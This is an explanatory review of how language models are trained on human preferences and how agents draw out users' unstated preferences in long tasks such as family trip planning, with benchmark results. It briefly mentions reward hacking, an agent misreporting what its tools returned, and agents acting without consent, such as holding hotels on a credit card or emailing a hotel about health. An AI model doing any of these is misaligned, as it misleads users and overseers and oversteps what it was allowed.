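# Aligning language models with human preferences in planning and other long, open-ended tasks

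## How preference training works, and what changes when the output is a plan or a long task

Preference alignment trains a language model to produce outputs that match what people want, as shown by their choices, ratings, instructions or corrections. Developers first adjust the model's parameters until it is good at predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text, much of it from the internet. The model learns to write fluently, but this training doesn't reward it for doing what a user asks. Developers therefore train it further. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

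*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI applied RLHF to GPT-3. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter version trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Most of the requests were modest, such as listing five ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career or writing a short story about a bear who befriends a seal. Language models now also produce travel plans, research reports and software changes, and for those outputs several assumptions behind RLHF no longer hold.

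### Two replies and a choice

OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts. The model learned to imitate these answers. It then produced several answers to each prompt in a larger set of about 33,000, and the contractors ranked them from best to worst. Each ranking can be broken down into pairs of answers, which are the basic unit of the method.

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical pair of replies. A student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The labeller prefers the polite reply, which offers a short apology with a new deadline, to one that advises the student to say they were busy and let the professor deal with it.

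Nobody can sit beside the model and make such choices millions of times, so the developers train a reward model, a second model that gives an output a score predicting how people would judge it. It is usually a copy of the language model with an extra layer that produces a single number. The link between scores and choices comes from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons that belongs to the same family as the models researchers have used to study how people choose between means of transport. For a prompt $x$ and two replies $y_1$ and $y_2$ with scores $r(x,y_1)$ and $r(x,y_2)$, the chance that a person prefers the first is

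$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Say the polite reply scores 2.0 and the rude one 1.0. Then $e^{2} \approx 7.39$ and $e^{1} \approx 2.72$, and $7.39/(7.39+2.72)$ comes to about 73%. Only the gap matters: scores of 12 and 11 also give 73%. A gap of zero gives 50%, and a gap of three gives 95%.

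Training the reward model means choosing parameters that give high probability to the choices people made. For a pair in which the labeller preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss is $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. With the scores above, the loss is 0.31 if the labeller chose the polite reply and 1.31 if they chose the rude one, so a surprising choice changes the scores more than an expected one.

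In the last stage the language model answers fresh prompts, about 31,000 of them in OpenAI's case, and no person labels the answers. The reward model scores each one, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The objective has two parts:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big).$$

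Here $\pi$ is the model being trained and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy from before this stage. The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far $\pi$ has moved from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained only on answers of a certain kind, and its scores mean little for text unlike them. If the penalty is too small, training tends to find odd answers that score well but that nobody would want. This is called reward hacking, which means raising the score used in training without improving what the score is meant to measure.

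### Direct preference optimisation

Reinforcement learning on a large model is costly and often unstable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip it. For any reward function, the objective above has an exact best solution: take the reference model's probability for each reply, multiply it by $e^{r/\beta}$, and rescale so that the probabilities add up to one. Turning that equation round gives the reward in terms of the model:

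$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The rescaling constant $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible reply, which makes it impractical to compute. But it is the same for both replies to a prompt, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between their scores, so it cancels. The result is a loss in which the language model's own probabilities do the work of the reward model:

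$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right),$$

averaged over the pairs in the dataset. Suppose training has made the polite reply twice as likely as it was and the rude one half as likely. The ratio of the two changes is four, and with $\beta = 0.5$ the formula implies a two-in-three chance that a person prefers the polite reply. Each update raises the probability of the preferred reply and lowers that of the other, and it does so more strongly where the model still has the pair in the wrong order.

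In the original experiments, direct preference optimisation (DPO) matched or beat standard RLHF at controlling sentiment, summarising and single-turn dialogue. Its weakness is that it learns only from the pairs in its dataset. Zeng and colleagues illustrate this with three possible answers and data showing only that the first is preferred to the second. The DPO loss is just as low for a model that puts some of its probability on the third answer, which nobody has judged, whereas RLHF puts all of it on the first. They also report that, on a public dialogue dataset, a GPT-4 judge preferred the RLHF model's output in 42% of cases and the DPO model's in 30%, with the rest tied. Poor coverage is presumably a bigger problem for travel plans than for emails, since any dataset will include only a tiny fraction of the possible trips.

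### A trip for four

Two adults, a toddler and a grandparent who walks with difficulty want to take a five-day trip on a budget of 3,000 euros. One of the adults asks an AI system to plan it, and the system drafts two itineraries and asks which is better. The formal method is the same as for two short answers. Each itinerary gets a score, and the difference between the scores gives the chance that the adult picks the first. However, how much the model can learn from the choice changes when the options are whole plans.

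The two email replies take well under a minute to read. Comparing the two itineraries properly could take most of an evening, because each has flights, a hotel or two, a dozen outings, meals, transfers and a table of costs. A tired parent will probably skim both and choose the one with the nicer-looking hotel.

Careful reading would not be enough to judge a travel plan either. A labeller can see rudeness in the sentence that contains it, but "ten minutes' walk from the station" looks fine on the page even if the walk is uphill over cobbles. The difference is one of degree, because chat replies can hide faults too. On tasks where the answer should have used only the supplied text, Ouyang and colleagues found that their trained models still made things up 21% of the time, and a labeller in a hurry could miss that. But the labeller can at least check a false statement in a chat reply while reading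 it, whereas much of what makes a trip good or bad has not happened yet when the labeller judges the plan.

The parts of a plan also affect one another. Deleting a clumsy sentence from the email leaves the rest intact, but in the itinerary, a cheap flight that lands at eleven at night frees up money for the better hotel and ruins the toddler's first day. A hotel on a hill makes every morning and evening harder for the grandparent. An adult who rated the flight, hotel and outings separately could approve of each and still get a bad holiday.

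The student with the late assignment also knew what they wanted, and a stranger could judge the replies for them because most people agree on what is polite to a professor. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits a model to the preferences of a particular group, mostly the labellers and the researchers. This hardly matters for the email but matters a great deal for the trip, where the family may also not know what it wants until it sees some options.

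The family also has no single ranking. Suppose one adult prefers the seaside to a city and a city to a lake. The other adult prefers the city, then the lake, then the seaside, and the grandparent prefers the lake, then the seaside, then the city. Each ranking is sensible, but the majority preferences run in a circle, since two of the three prefer the seaside to the city, two prefer the city to the lake, and two prefer the lake to the seaside. Zeng and colleagues give an abstract version of this pattern as a limitation of the Bradley–Terry model, which cannot represent circular preferences because it puts every option on one scale.

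### Steps, outcomes and constraints

An agent that plans the trip does more than write. It searches for flights, reads the results, asks whether the grandparent can manage stairs, drops one hotel and looks for another. The full record of this work, with its messages, reasoning, tool calls and their results, is a trajectory. Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Turn*, write it as

$$\tau = (q_1, r_1, q_2, r_2, \ldots, q_T, r_T),$$

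where $q_t$ is what the model has in front of it at step $t$ and $r_t$ is what it does in response (a reply or an action here, where $r$ earlier stood for a score). The number of steps from start to finish, $T$, is the horizon. A single chat reply is the case $T = 1$. In a longer trajectory each action affects what the model sees next. The question about stairs does nothing for the itinerary at the moment the agent asks it, but the answer may rule out half the hotels, so the worth of a step depends partly on the steps it makes possible.

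Under outcome supervision, the family judges the itinerary once, when it is finished. Under process supervision, a person or model judges each step, such as a search or the choice of a hotel. If the family dislikes the finished plan, someone or something still has to work out which of perhaps sixty steps went wrong, a problem called credit assignment. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Aligning Agents via Planning* that evaluators should look at an agent's intermediate steps as well as the result, partly because a fluent final answer can contradict what the agent's own tools returned. If the agent retrieves a page showing that a hotel has no lift but writes that the hotel is fully accessible, a person who reads only the itinerary won't notice the error.

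The family's budget is a hard constraint, which a plan must meet to be usable. So is step-free access, if the grandparent cannot climb stairs at all. A quieter hotel is a soft preference, which the family would trade against others, such as a shorter transfer. A single reward score obscures this distinction by letting any quality make up for any other, so a delightful plan 400 euros over budget may outscore a dull one that the family can afford. Wang and colleagues make a related distinction when they grade agents' plans. They give a trajectory the lowest mark if it includes facts attributed to a tool that never returned them, but treat inefficiency as a less serious fault.

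### The tasks, and how long agents now work alone

The same difficulties also arise in research reports that draw on many sources, changes to a software project, and most jobs in which an agent uses a browser, a calendar or a code editor for a long stretch. *AgencyBench* (Liu, 2026) contains 138 such tasks, drawn from everyday uses of AI and grouped into 32 scenarios. A scenario takes an average of 90 tool calls, a million tokens and hours of running time. Agents in real use have run for at least that long. In *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*, Blahunka (2026) timed a night in November 2026 when coding agents built 11 features of a phone app, one after another, over 14.6 hours. Another agent approved their plans and merged the results. The model was working for only 26% of that time, and the rest went to idle waiting and tool calls such as builds and tests.

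Those are running times. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes a different measure with a similar name, the "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured in a human expert's working time, that an agent has a 50% chance of completing. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR's November 2026 update put tasks of about a human work week within reach of the best models, and that this length was doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

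Progress has been quickest where a program can check the answer. In mathematics and coding, developers can often reward the language model directly for a correct result or a passed test, without a learned reward model. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Even when an answer can be checked, the check can miss other qualities that matter. An early version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, trained only with rule-based rewards of this kind, mixed languages in its answers, and as Zeng and colleagues recount, its developers went back to demonstrations and preference data to fix that. For the family's trip, a program can add up the costs but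 cannot judge whether the third day is too much for the grandparent.

Researchers disagree about where the training signal for such tasks should come from. The option closest to ordinary RLHF is to compare whole outputs, such as two itineraries. Supporters of process supervision would instead rate each step, such as a search or booking. Others would list what a good trip requires, give each item a weight, and score the plan against the list. The assistant could also learn the family's preferences during the work by asking questions and showing options. Some researchers would train on results, such as whether the family kept to the plan or had abandoned it by the third day.

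## Preferences that people find hard to state in advance

The family's request for a travel plan leaves out most of what will decide whether they enjoy the trip. The adult who types it knows some of the missing details but forgets them or thinks them too obvious to mention. Other wishes turn out to be negotiable or impossible on the family's budget, and a few will occur to the adult only after seeing the options. This affects training as well as planning, because people can give feedback only on wishes they have formed and can express.

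### Four kinds of missing preference

*ACCORD* (2026) presents a benchmark in which an agent shops or books travel for a user simulated by a language model. The benchmark scores the agent's final purchase or booking between 0 and 1 on each of the user's preferences, which come in four kinds.

Some preferences are firm but unstated. For example, an adult booking a room to share with a toddler needs a cot, and will say so as soon as the assistant asks about beds. A booking without a cot scores 0 on this preference.

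Other preferences are flexible, such as the family's preference for a quieter hotel. In the benchmark's travel tasks, a booking that misses a flexible preference still scores between 0.3 and 0.7 on that preference. The simulated user mentions the flexibility only after the agent reports trouble, so an agent that doesn't report trouble never learns which preferences it can compromise on.

A preference can also be impossible to satisfy. Suppose the adult wants a direct flight that lands before lunch, but no airline sells one within the budget. The assistant has to learn of this preference, discover that no flight meets it, tell the adult, and ask what they would accept instead, which might be an evening arrival and a first night near the airport. A plan that satisfies this second choice gets full credit.

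Finally, people can form a new preference in response to something the agent shows them. When the assistant mentions that one apartment has a small kitchen, the adult realises that they could cook the toddler's dinner there instead of everyone going to a restaurant each night. The benchmark's example is a runner who first hears of carbon-fibre plates when an agent describes a shoe that has one. A general question such as "Anything else you'd like?" would not have produced either wish. The benchmark's simulated user deflects such questions and reveals the preference only when the agent brings up the specific feature.

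The preferences for a cot and a quiet hotel are latent, meaning the person has them but has not stated them. The preference for a kitchen is constructed, meaning the person forms it only during the task.

A choice between two finished itineraries would reveal little of this. If neither includes a cot, the omission lowers both plans' scores equally, so the adult's choice provides no information about cots. Similarly, if both flights have a stopover, the assistant can't learn from a choice between them which compromise the family would have picked if asked.

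### Hints, and details that arrive late

People may express a preference in a way that is easy to miss, even when they are happy to share it. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu et al., 2025) describes three traits of real requests. They are underspecified, because people start asking before they have worked out their goals; incremental, because the goals emerge over several messages; and indirect, because people soften or hide what they mean for social or strategic reasons. For example, a simulated traveller in *UserBench* who wants direct flights says only that they keep a packed schedule and like routes with little time in transit.

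An adult planning a family trip may state a preference indirectly because a grandparent is reading over their shoulder. They might write "we do like to stop for coffee" to mean that no walk should last more than fifteen minutes. An assistant that takes this literally will add café stops but may not limit the walks.

When a preference comes up late, the agent may already have gone a long way in the wrong direction. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (Tsaknakis, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a simulated user who asks for restaurants in Mumbai but doesn't mention that they avoid spicy food. GPT-4o mini asked about dietary needs in its third question. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, didn't ask until its fifth, although the user had answered everything truthfully. After the user said they were curious about Indian dishes, the model asked about regions, then dishes from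 Maharashtra, then festivals.

### Preferences that last for one afternoon

A stored profile would cover the cot and the spicy food, but it would help less with preferences that depend on what else is going on that day. In *I Want It That Way*, Lawless, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023) studied these preferences by asking 64 people at a large technology company to keep a diary of the meetings they scheduled over one week. For each of the 114 meetings, the participant first typed a request as if to a chatbot, then saw suggested times from an ordinary calendar tool and wrote down any preferences they had in response.

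People left out the length of the meeting in 57% of their first requests and the time frame in 28%. Once they saw suggestions, they stated 211 further preferences. Just over half of these were about the day or the hour. The rest were about events already in the calendar, commitments outside work, gaps between meetings, who had to be there, the length of the meeting, and the room.

Participants also described relevant information that was missing from the calendar. One wanted a group meeting before two o'clock because they were meeting one of the attendees alone at two and wanted to keep that conversation for other topics. Another couldn't tell whether the blocks in colleagues' calendars were real meetings or time they had reserved for themselves. No profile would have contained the two o'clock preference, because it applied only to that day. The family's trip will involve many preferences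 like this, such as whether to visit the museum before or after lunch, which depends on how the toddler slept.

The diaries are better evidence that people fail to mention preferences they already have than that they form new ones on the spot. Someone who turns down a nine o'clock meeting because of the school run already knew about the school run, and the suggested time only reminded them to mention it. Lawless and colleagues elsewhere give an example closer to a constructed preference, in which a person decides they want a fifteen-minute break only after seeing more than two hours of back-to-back meetings.

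### Preferences about how the work gets done

People also care about pace, risk, side effects and when the assistant should consult them. Pace is the easiest of these to see in a finished plan. *TripTailor* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) counts an itinerary's intensity among a traveller's personal preferences, alongside cuisine and spending habits. It compares language models' plans with real itineraries from online travel agencies for 40 Chinese cities. When GPT-4o was asked directly for a plan, 96.6% of its plans passed every feasibility check, and 22.6% passed every check for sensible planning, such as reasonable visit lengths and staying on budget. Only 7.5% reached the level of the real itinerary. GPT-4o is old by now, and some of the comparisons were automated, so the exact figures matter less than the gap between feasible plans and plans a traveller would want.

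People find it hard to state how much risk they will accept because the amount depends on who is with them. Someone might take a 45-minute connection to save 200 euros when travelling alone, but refuse it when travelling with a toddler and a grandparent who walks slowly. A question like "how much risk are you comfortable with?" is unlikely to reveal that difference.

The itinerary may not show the agent's side effects or when it consulted the family. The agent could hold three hotels on the family's credit card while it decides between them, or email a hotel about the grandparent's health without asking. The adult probably wants the agent to check with them before it pays a nonrefundable deposit, but not to message them about every café. Two agents could produce the same five-day itinerary even if one asked only at the right moments and the other interrupted forty times. A person who compared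 only the itineraries would have no reason to prefer either agent.

There is much less experimental evidence on these preferences than on preferences about hotels and flights. The scoring in *ACCORD* uses only the final outcome and a preference about that outcome, so it cannot account for preferences about the agent's conduct. *ACCORD* also acknowledges that it leaves out trust and frustration during the interaction. Complaints from real coding sessions are a better source of evidence on conduct, trust and frustration.

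### Whether the preference exists before the question

People may have some preferences that are hard to retrieve, but a long line of work in psychology makes the stronger claim that many preferences don't exist until people construct them. Fischhoff, Lichtenstein and Slovic (2012), in *Constructing Preferences From Labile Values*, argue that people cannot know what they want in every situation and have to build specific preferences out of more basic values. The adult values the grandparent's comfort and their own rest, but has never had to decide whether a lift matters more than a balcony. Bettman, Luce and Payne (1998), in *Constructive Consumer Choice Processes*, trace this to limits on how much information people can process. They argue that consumers often lack well-defined preferences and construct them using whatever strategy suits the task.

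In his 1995 review *The Construction of Preference*, the psychologist Paul Slovic argues that people often form their preferences when they are asked for them. He illustrates this with a joke about three baseball umpires. One calls balls and strikes as he sees them, another calls them as they are, and the third says, "They ain't nothing till I call them." Slovic's main evidence is a set of experiments with bets, one of which took place on the floor of a Las Vegas casino.

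Gamblers there saw pairs of bets like this one. The safe bet gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24. The long shot gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5. Each is worth 9 chips on average:

$$\tfrac{11}{12}(12) - \tfrac{1}{12}(24) = 9, \qquad \tfrac{2}{12}(79) - \tfrac{10}{12}(5) = 9.$$

The gamblers chose each bet about equally often. The experimenters then asked them for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of those who had chosen the safe bet, 87% put a higher price on the long shot. Slovic's explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, usually by too little, whereas people choosing between bets pay more attention to the odds.

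Economists, whose theories assume that people have stable preferences, tried hard to eliminate the effect. David Grether and Charles Plott listed thirteen possible flaws in the psychologists' work, including the possibility that people behave differently around psychologists, and designed experiments to rule them out, but the reversals remained. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman later found that only 10% of the reversals came from circular preferences, while the other 90% occurred because people's answers depended on how they were asked.

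Preference training relies on answers like these. Choosing between bets resembles comparing two replies, and pricing a bet resembles rating one reply, so two developers who collected different kinds of feedback from the same people could train models towards different things. It is less clear how far this carries over from bets to holidays. Reversals fell from 41% to 24% when some prizes were things like a dinner for two or a week's cinema pass instead of money. Two teams also eliminated them in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency, but a family that takes one big trip a year gets very little practice.

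### A user who is still learning

Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, turn the idea of construction into a formal model, COPREF. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be the set of features that could matter, such as a hotel's price, its noise and its lift. At turn $t$ of a conversation the person has a view on only some of these, and that subset is their preference state, $S_t \subseteq \mathcal{F}$. Most earlier benchmarks assume an expert user, for whom $S_t = \mathcal{F}$ from the start, so the agent can ask about any feature and get an answer. In COPREF the state starts small and grows:

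$$S_{t+1} = S_t \cup U_t,$$

where $U_t$ is the set of features that the agent's latest message brought up in a way that lets the person form a view.

What is needed to draw out a preference depends on the type of feature, which the model classifies using a distinction economists drew in the 1970s. A question is enough for a search feature, such as how many beds the family needs, because the adult can simply answer it. An experience feature requires an example. The adult may not know whether they would prefer a guesthouse around a courtyard or a modern tower until they see pictures of both. A credence feature requires an explanation. Some travel insurance excludes existing medical conditions, and someone who doesn't know that can't have a view on which exclusions are acceptable. Examples and explanations also work for search features, but a question alone doesn't work for the other two types.

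At the end, the person judges the options using only the features they have learned about. If nobody explained the exclusions, the family may pick the wrong insurance policy even when the right one is on the list.

To test the model, Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater with an AI assistant. Each person answered questions about ten features, including price, material, neckline and shoulder style. They could state a preference, say that they didn't care, or say that they were unsure and ask for either examples or an explanation. Everyone asked for help at least once; 44% asked for both examples and explanations, and the other 56% asked for only one of the two. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after getting an explanation. They needed help with different features, and gender was the only feature that fell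 into the same category for everyone.

In this small study, "unlocked" means only that the person typed something into a box after seeing the material. The researchers didn't check whether the preference lasted or would have changed what the person bought. There was no comparison group of unsure people who were asked the same question again without seeing the material, and some of them would presumably have typed something too. People may also have pressed the button offering examples just because it was there. The participants came by word of mouth, and most were young and used AI often. Still, they were choosing a sweater, which most adults have done many times. They would probably have at least as much trouble stating their preferences for a hotel in a city they have never visited.

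COPREF is also less radical than Slovic's theory. Its simulated user forms a view after a single example or explanation and never forgets or revises it, which the paper acknowledges is a simplification. More importantly, the preferred value of each feature is fixed in advance by a target item that the user has in mind without knowing it. The agent can affect when the user finds out what they want, but not what they want. If people construct preferences as they choose, as Slovic's theory holds, showing the family the courtyard guesthouse first may leave them wanting something different than if they had seen the tower first, and COPREF cannot represent this effect.

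### How agents do when the user cannot say everything

In *UserBench*, models tested in mid-2025 found answers that met all of the simulated traveller's wishes about 20% of the time on average. Qian and colleagues also found that drawing out preferences and acting on them are separate skills. Claude 4 Sonnet uncovered 34% of the traveller's preferences and GPT-4o uncovered 27%, but GPT-4o made slightly better bookings. Longer conversations didn't reliably help, because many models used the extra turns to repeat themselves or drift off topic.

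CoShop, the benchmark built on COPREF, tests the more difficult case of a user who is still forming their preferences. The agent talks to a simulated shopper for up to five turns, searches a catalogue of clothes, films or books, and recommends five items. The pair succeed if the shopper picks the target item. Saracay and colleagues tested two Claude models (Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Haiku 4.5), two of OpenAI's GPT models (GPT-5.2 and the smaller GPT-4.1 mini) and the open model gpt-oss-120b. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when it received the full list of preferences at the outset, but the pair succeeded 27.6% of the time when the shopper was still forming them.

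Part of that drop comes from having to ask at all, and GPT-5.2's results help separate this from other causes. It scored 57.0% with shoppers who could answer any question about any feature, but 27.7% with shoppers who needed examples and explanations for some features. The agents' instructions included a summary of the theory, yet the median number of explanations was zero for every model. The agents did show examples, but tended to describe the features the shopper had already mentioned. When the researchers replaced those descriptions with complete ones from the catalogue, GPT-4.1 mini's success rate rose from 36% to 46%. Giving agents the shopper's purchase history made no significant difference.

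GPT-4.1 mini did best overall, ahead of newer and larger models. It used all five turns, while GPT-5.2 stopped after two turns in 37% of its conversations and started searching. In a fifth of its questions, GPT-5.2 also asked shoppers to confirm things they had already said clearly.

The size of the drop depends on how the benchmark decides which features are hard, and this is its weakest part. It classes a feature as a search feature if the customer bought it more often than its share of the catalogue would predict, as an experience feature if they bought it at about that rate, and as a credence feature if it is rare or they tended to avoid it. This rule makes the author's name a credence feature for all 100 simulated readers, although people don't need a technical explanation to want a book by a particular writer. CoShop is good evidence that the agents rarely explain anything, but weaker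 evidence of how much real shoppers lose as a result.

*ACCORD* tested Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 100 shopping tasks and 100 travel tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, satisfying every preference in at most 29.1% of the shopping tasks and 21.0% of the travel tasks. The all-or-nothing measure makes these results sound worse than they are. A shopping task has about five preferences, so an agent that met each one independently 76% of the time would meet all five in about 25% of tasks. With the ordinary prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an average shopping score of 0.76 and met every preference in 25.7% of tasks. A travel task has about eleven preferences, so an agent has more chances to miss one.

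The scores for each kind of preference are more informative. They are averages for the two strongest models, using the ordinary prompt, over the tasks they completed.

| Kind of preference | Claude Sonnet 4.5, shopping | GPT-5.1, shopping | Claude Sonnet 4.5, travel | GPT-5.1, travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm but unstated | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.68 |
| Flexible | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
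| Impossible to satisfy | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| Triggered | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.65 | 0.49 |

Triggered preferences were the hardest kind for every model on the shopping tasks. The paper says the same of the travel tasks, but there Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly worse on impossible preferences, and GPT-5.1 did about equally badly on both kinds. A likely reason is that the shopping catalogue has over a million products, while a traveller has only about 14 flights or hotels to choose from, so an agent can book one with the right hidden feature by luck. Luck helps much less with impossible preferences, because for each one the designers added a decoy that meets every other wish but fails the fallback.

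Luck may also explain some of the good scores in the top row. In at least half of the shopping tasks it completed, DeepSeek-V3.2 sent the shopper no messages, and it still averaged 0.71 on firm, unstated preferences. It can't have learned those preferences by asking, so either the opening request contained clues or ordinary products often happen to fit. The paper concludes that current models handle unstated preferences well, but this score measures what the agent bought, and a shopper with more unusual tastes might fare worse.

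The researchers also tried prompting the agent to decide, before every action, whether it was unsure of anything worth raising with the user, but this gave no consistent benefit. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of perfect results rose from 25.7% to 29.1% on shopping and fell from 21.0% to 19.0% on travel. The weaker models asked so many questions that they ran out of turns, and Llama's completion rate on travel tasks dropped from 95.7% to 22.5%. The researchers see this as a reason to train models to draw out preferences instead of prompting them to do so.

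OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since these tests, so some of the scores would probably be higher today. But general ability may not be enough, because an older, smaller model came out ahead on CoShop by spending more of its time interacting with the shopper.

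## The views that feedback should fall on whole outputs or on their steps

Researchers have developed some training methods that use comparisons of whole outputs, such as two itineraries, and others that use ratings of single steps. Much of their disagreement is about how much anyone can tell from a single step.

### The case for judging the whole

The quality of a plan depends on how its parts fit together. *TripScore* (2025), which trains travel planners on a score for the complete itinerary, points out that a minor edit can turn a feasible plan into an invalid one. Swapping Monday's outings with Tuesday's keeps the same outings but may send travelers to a museum on a day it is closed. Someone who scored each outing separately would give both versions the same scores.

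The value of a step can also depend on what happens after it, as with the agent's question about stairs. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that can either answer a query immediately or ask for more details. Answering is usually better, but not when the chatbot knows too little to answer well. A rater who sees only the two candidate messages can't tell which is better, because the user hasn't replied yet. If the rater prefers an immediate list of attractive hotels, the family's agent learns to skip the question about stairs.

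People find it easier to choose between two holiday plans than to say whether an agent's fourteenth search was a good one. To judge the search, they would have to read the log, work out what the agent was looking for and guess what else it could have done.

### Comparing entire conversations

Lang and colleagues turned this argument into a training method, Multi-turn Preference Optimization (MTPO). The agent holds two conversations that start from the same request $c$, and a judge reads both to the end and picks one. The method needs only the probability $P(x \succ x' \mid c)$ that the judge prefers the complete conversation $x$ to the other, $x'$. Individual turns aren't scored, so the method doesn't assume that the value of a conversation is the sum of the values of its turns.

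MTPO also drops the Bradley–Terry assumption that every option sits on one scale. It looks for a policy (a way of responding, here the model itself) that does as well as possible against its toughest opponent:

$$\pi^* \in \arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\pi'}\ P(\pi \succ \pi').$$

Such a policy wins, on average, at least half of its comparisons against any other. If the family prefers the seaside to the city, the city to the lake, and the lake to the seaside, the policy proposes each destination a third of the time. However, the family may not want the assistant to choose its destination at random.

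Training still has to change individual turns. For each turn, MTPO estimates the chance that the conversation will end up preferred to one that a comparison policy conducts from the beginning. Leaving out the penalty for drifting from the reference model, this is

$$Q(x_h, y_h) = \mathbb{E}\big[P(x_{\text{final}} \succ \pi') \mid x_h, y_h\big],$$

where $x_h$ is the conversation so far and $y_h$ is the agent's next message. The comparison policy is the agent's own current version. Say that conversations in which the agent asks about stairs win 70% of their comparisons, and those in which it doesn't ask win 45%. Training then makes the question more likely, although nobody rated the question.

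The main experiment used a simulated teacher and student. While explaining a topic, the teacher had to discover how the student learned best, for example through discussion. Lang and colleagues compared MTPO with ordinary single-turn RLHF, in which the judge rated two possible replies by their likely effect on the conversation. The judge preferred the conversations of the better MTPO variant 72% of the time with a model of 770 million parameters, and more than 90% of the time with one of 3 billion.

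The researchers also tried a stronger form of turn-level feedback, in which the conversation continued from each of the two replies and the judge compared the endings. MTPO won about 63% of comparisons against this version, according to a smaller judge. The researchers suggest that this version relies on estimates that become outdated as the model changes during training. If so, the result is stronger evidence against using outdated estimates than against turn-level feedback.

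These experiments involved no human participants. Google's Gemini Ultra supplied the preferences for training and also judged the main comparison. It read whole conversations both times, which favours a method that trains on whole conversations. The conversations were also only about ten turns long. However, a separate experiment suggests that comparing whole conversations need not lose much information. A simulated car dealer that learned only from such comparisons reached an average sale-price score of 58.6, compared with 58.4 for one that learned from the prices.

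### Direct preference optimisation on a full trajectory

DPO can also compare whole outputs, and it needs no new conversations during training. Let $h_t$ be everything the agent has in front of it at step $t$ and $a_t$ what it does next, with a plus for the preferred trajectory and a minus for the other. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{traj}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \sum_{t=1}^{T^+} \log \frac{\pi(a_t^+ \mid h_t^+)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t^+ \mid h_t^+)} - \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T^-} \log \frac{\pi(a_t^- \mid h_t^-)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t^- \mid h_t^-)}\right).$$

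This is the DPO loss for two chat replies, with the probability of each reply replaced by the product of the probabilities of the agent's actions. The probabilities of search results and other tool outputs cancel out of the loss, because the same flight query returns the same flights whichever model sends it.

The formula also shows the weakness of a single verdict on the whole output, which is that every step of the preferred output is weighted equally. If $\Delta$ stands for everything inside the outer brackets, the derivative of the loss with respect to each $\log \pi(a_t^+ \mid h_t^+)$ is $-\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)$, which doesn't depend on $t$. At the start of training $\Delta$ is zero, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the log-probability of each of the sixty steps behind the preferred itinerary gets the same upward push of 0.05. The search that found the step-free apartment is reinforced no more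 than a pointless search for car hire. Truong, Pandey and colleagues (2026) make this criticism of trajectory-level DPO in *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning*.

Reinforcement learning from final outcomes often has the same problem. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a popular method, samples several trajectories for one request and compares each one's score with the group's average. *Contextual Credit Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the usual version applies the same difference to every action in a trajectory.

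Supporters of whole-output feedback can reply that these errors average out. Pointless searches turn up in both winning and losing trajectories, so over many comparisons the updates for and against them roughly cancel, while useful steps keep being reinforced. This works for coding agents, whose developers can produce comparisons faster than a family can. *Building Coding Agents via Entropy-Enhanced Multi-Turn Preference Optimization* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses unit tests to rank trajectories, so that one whose code passes always beats one whose code fails.

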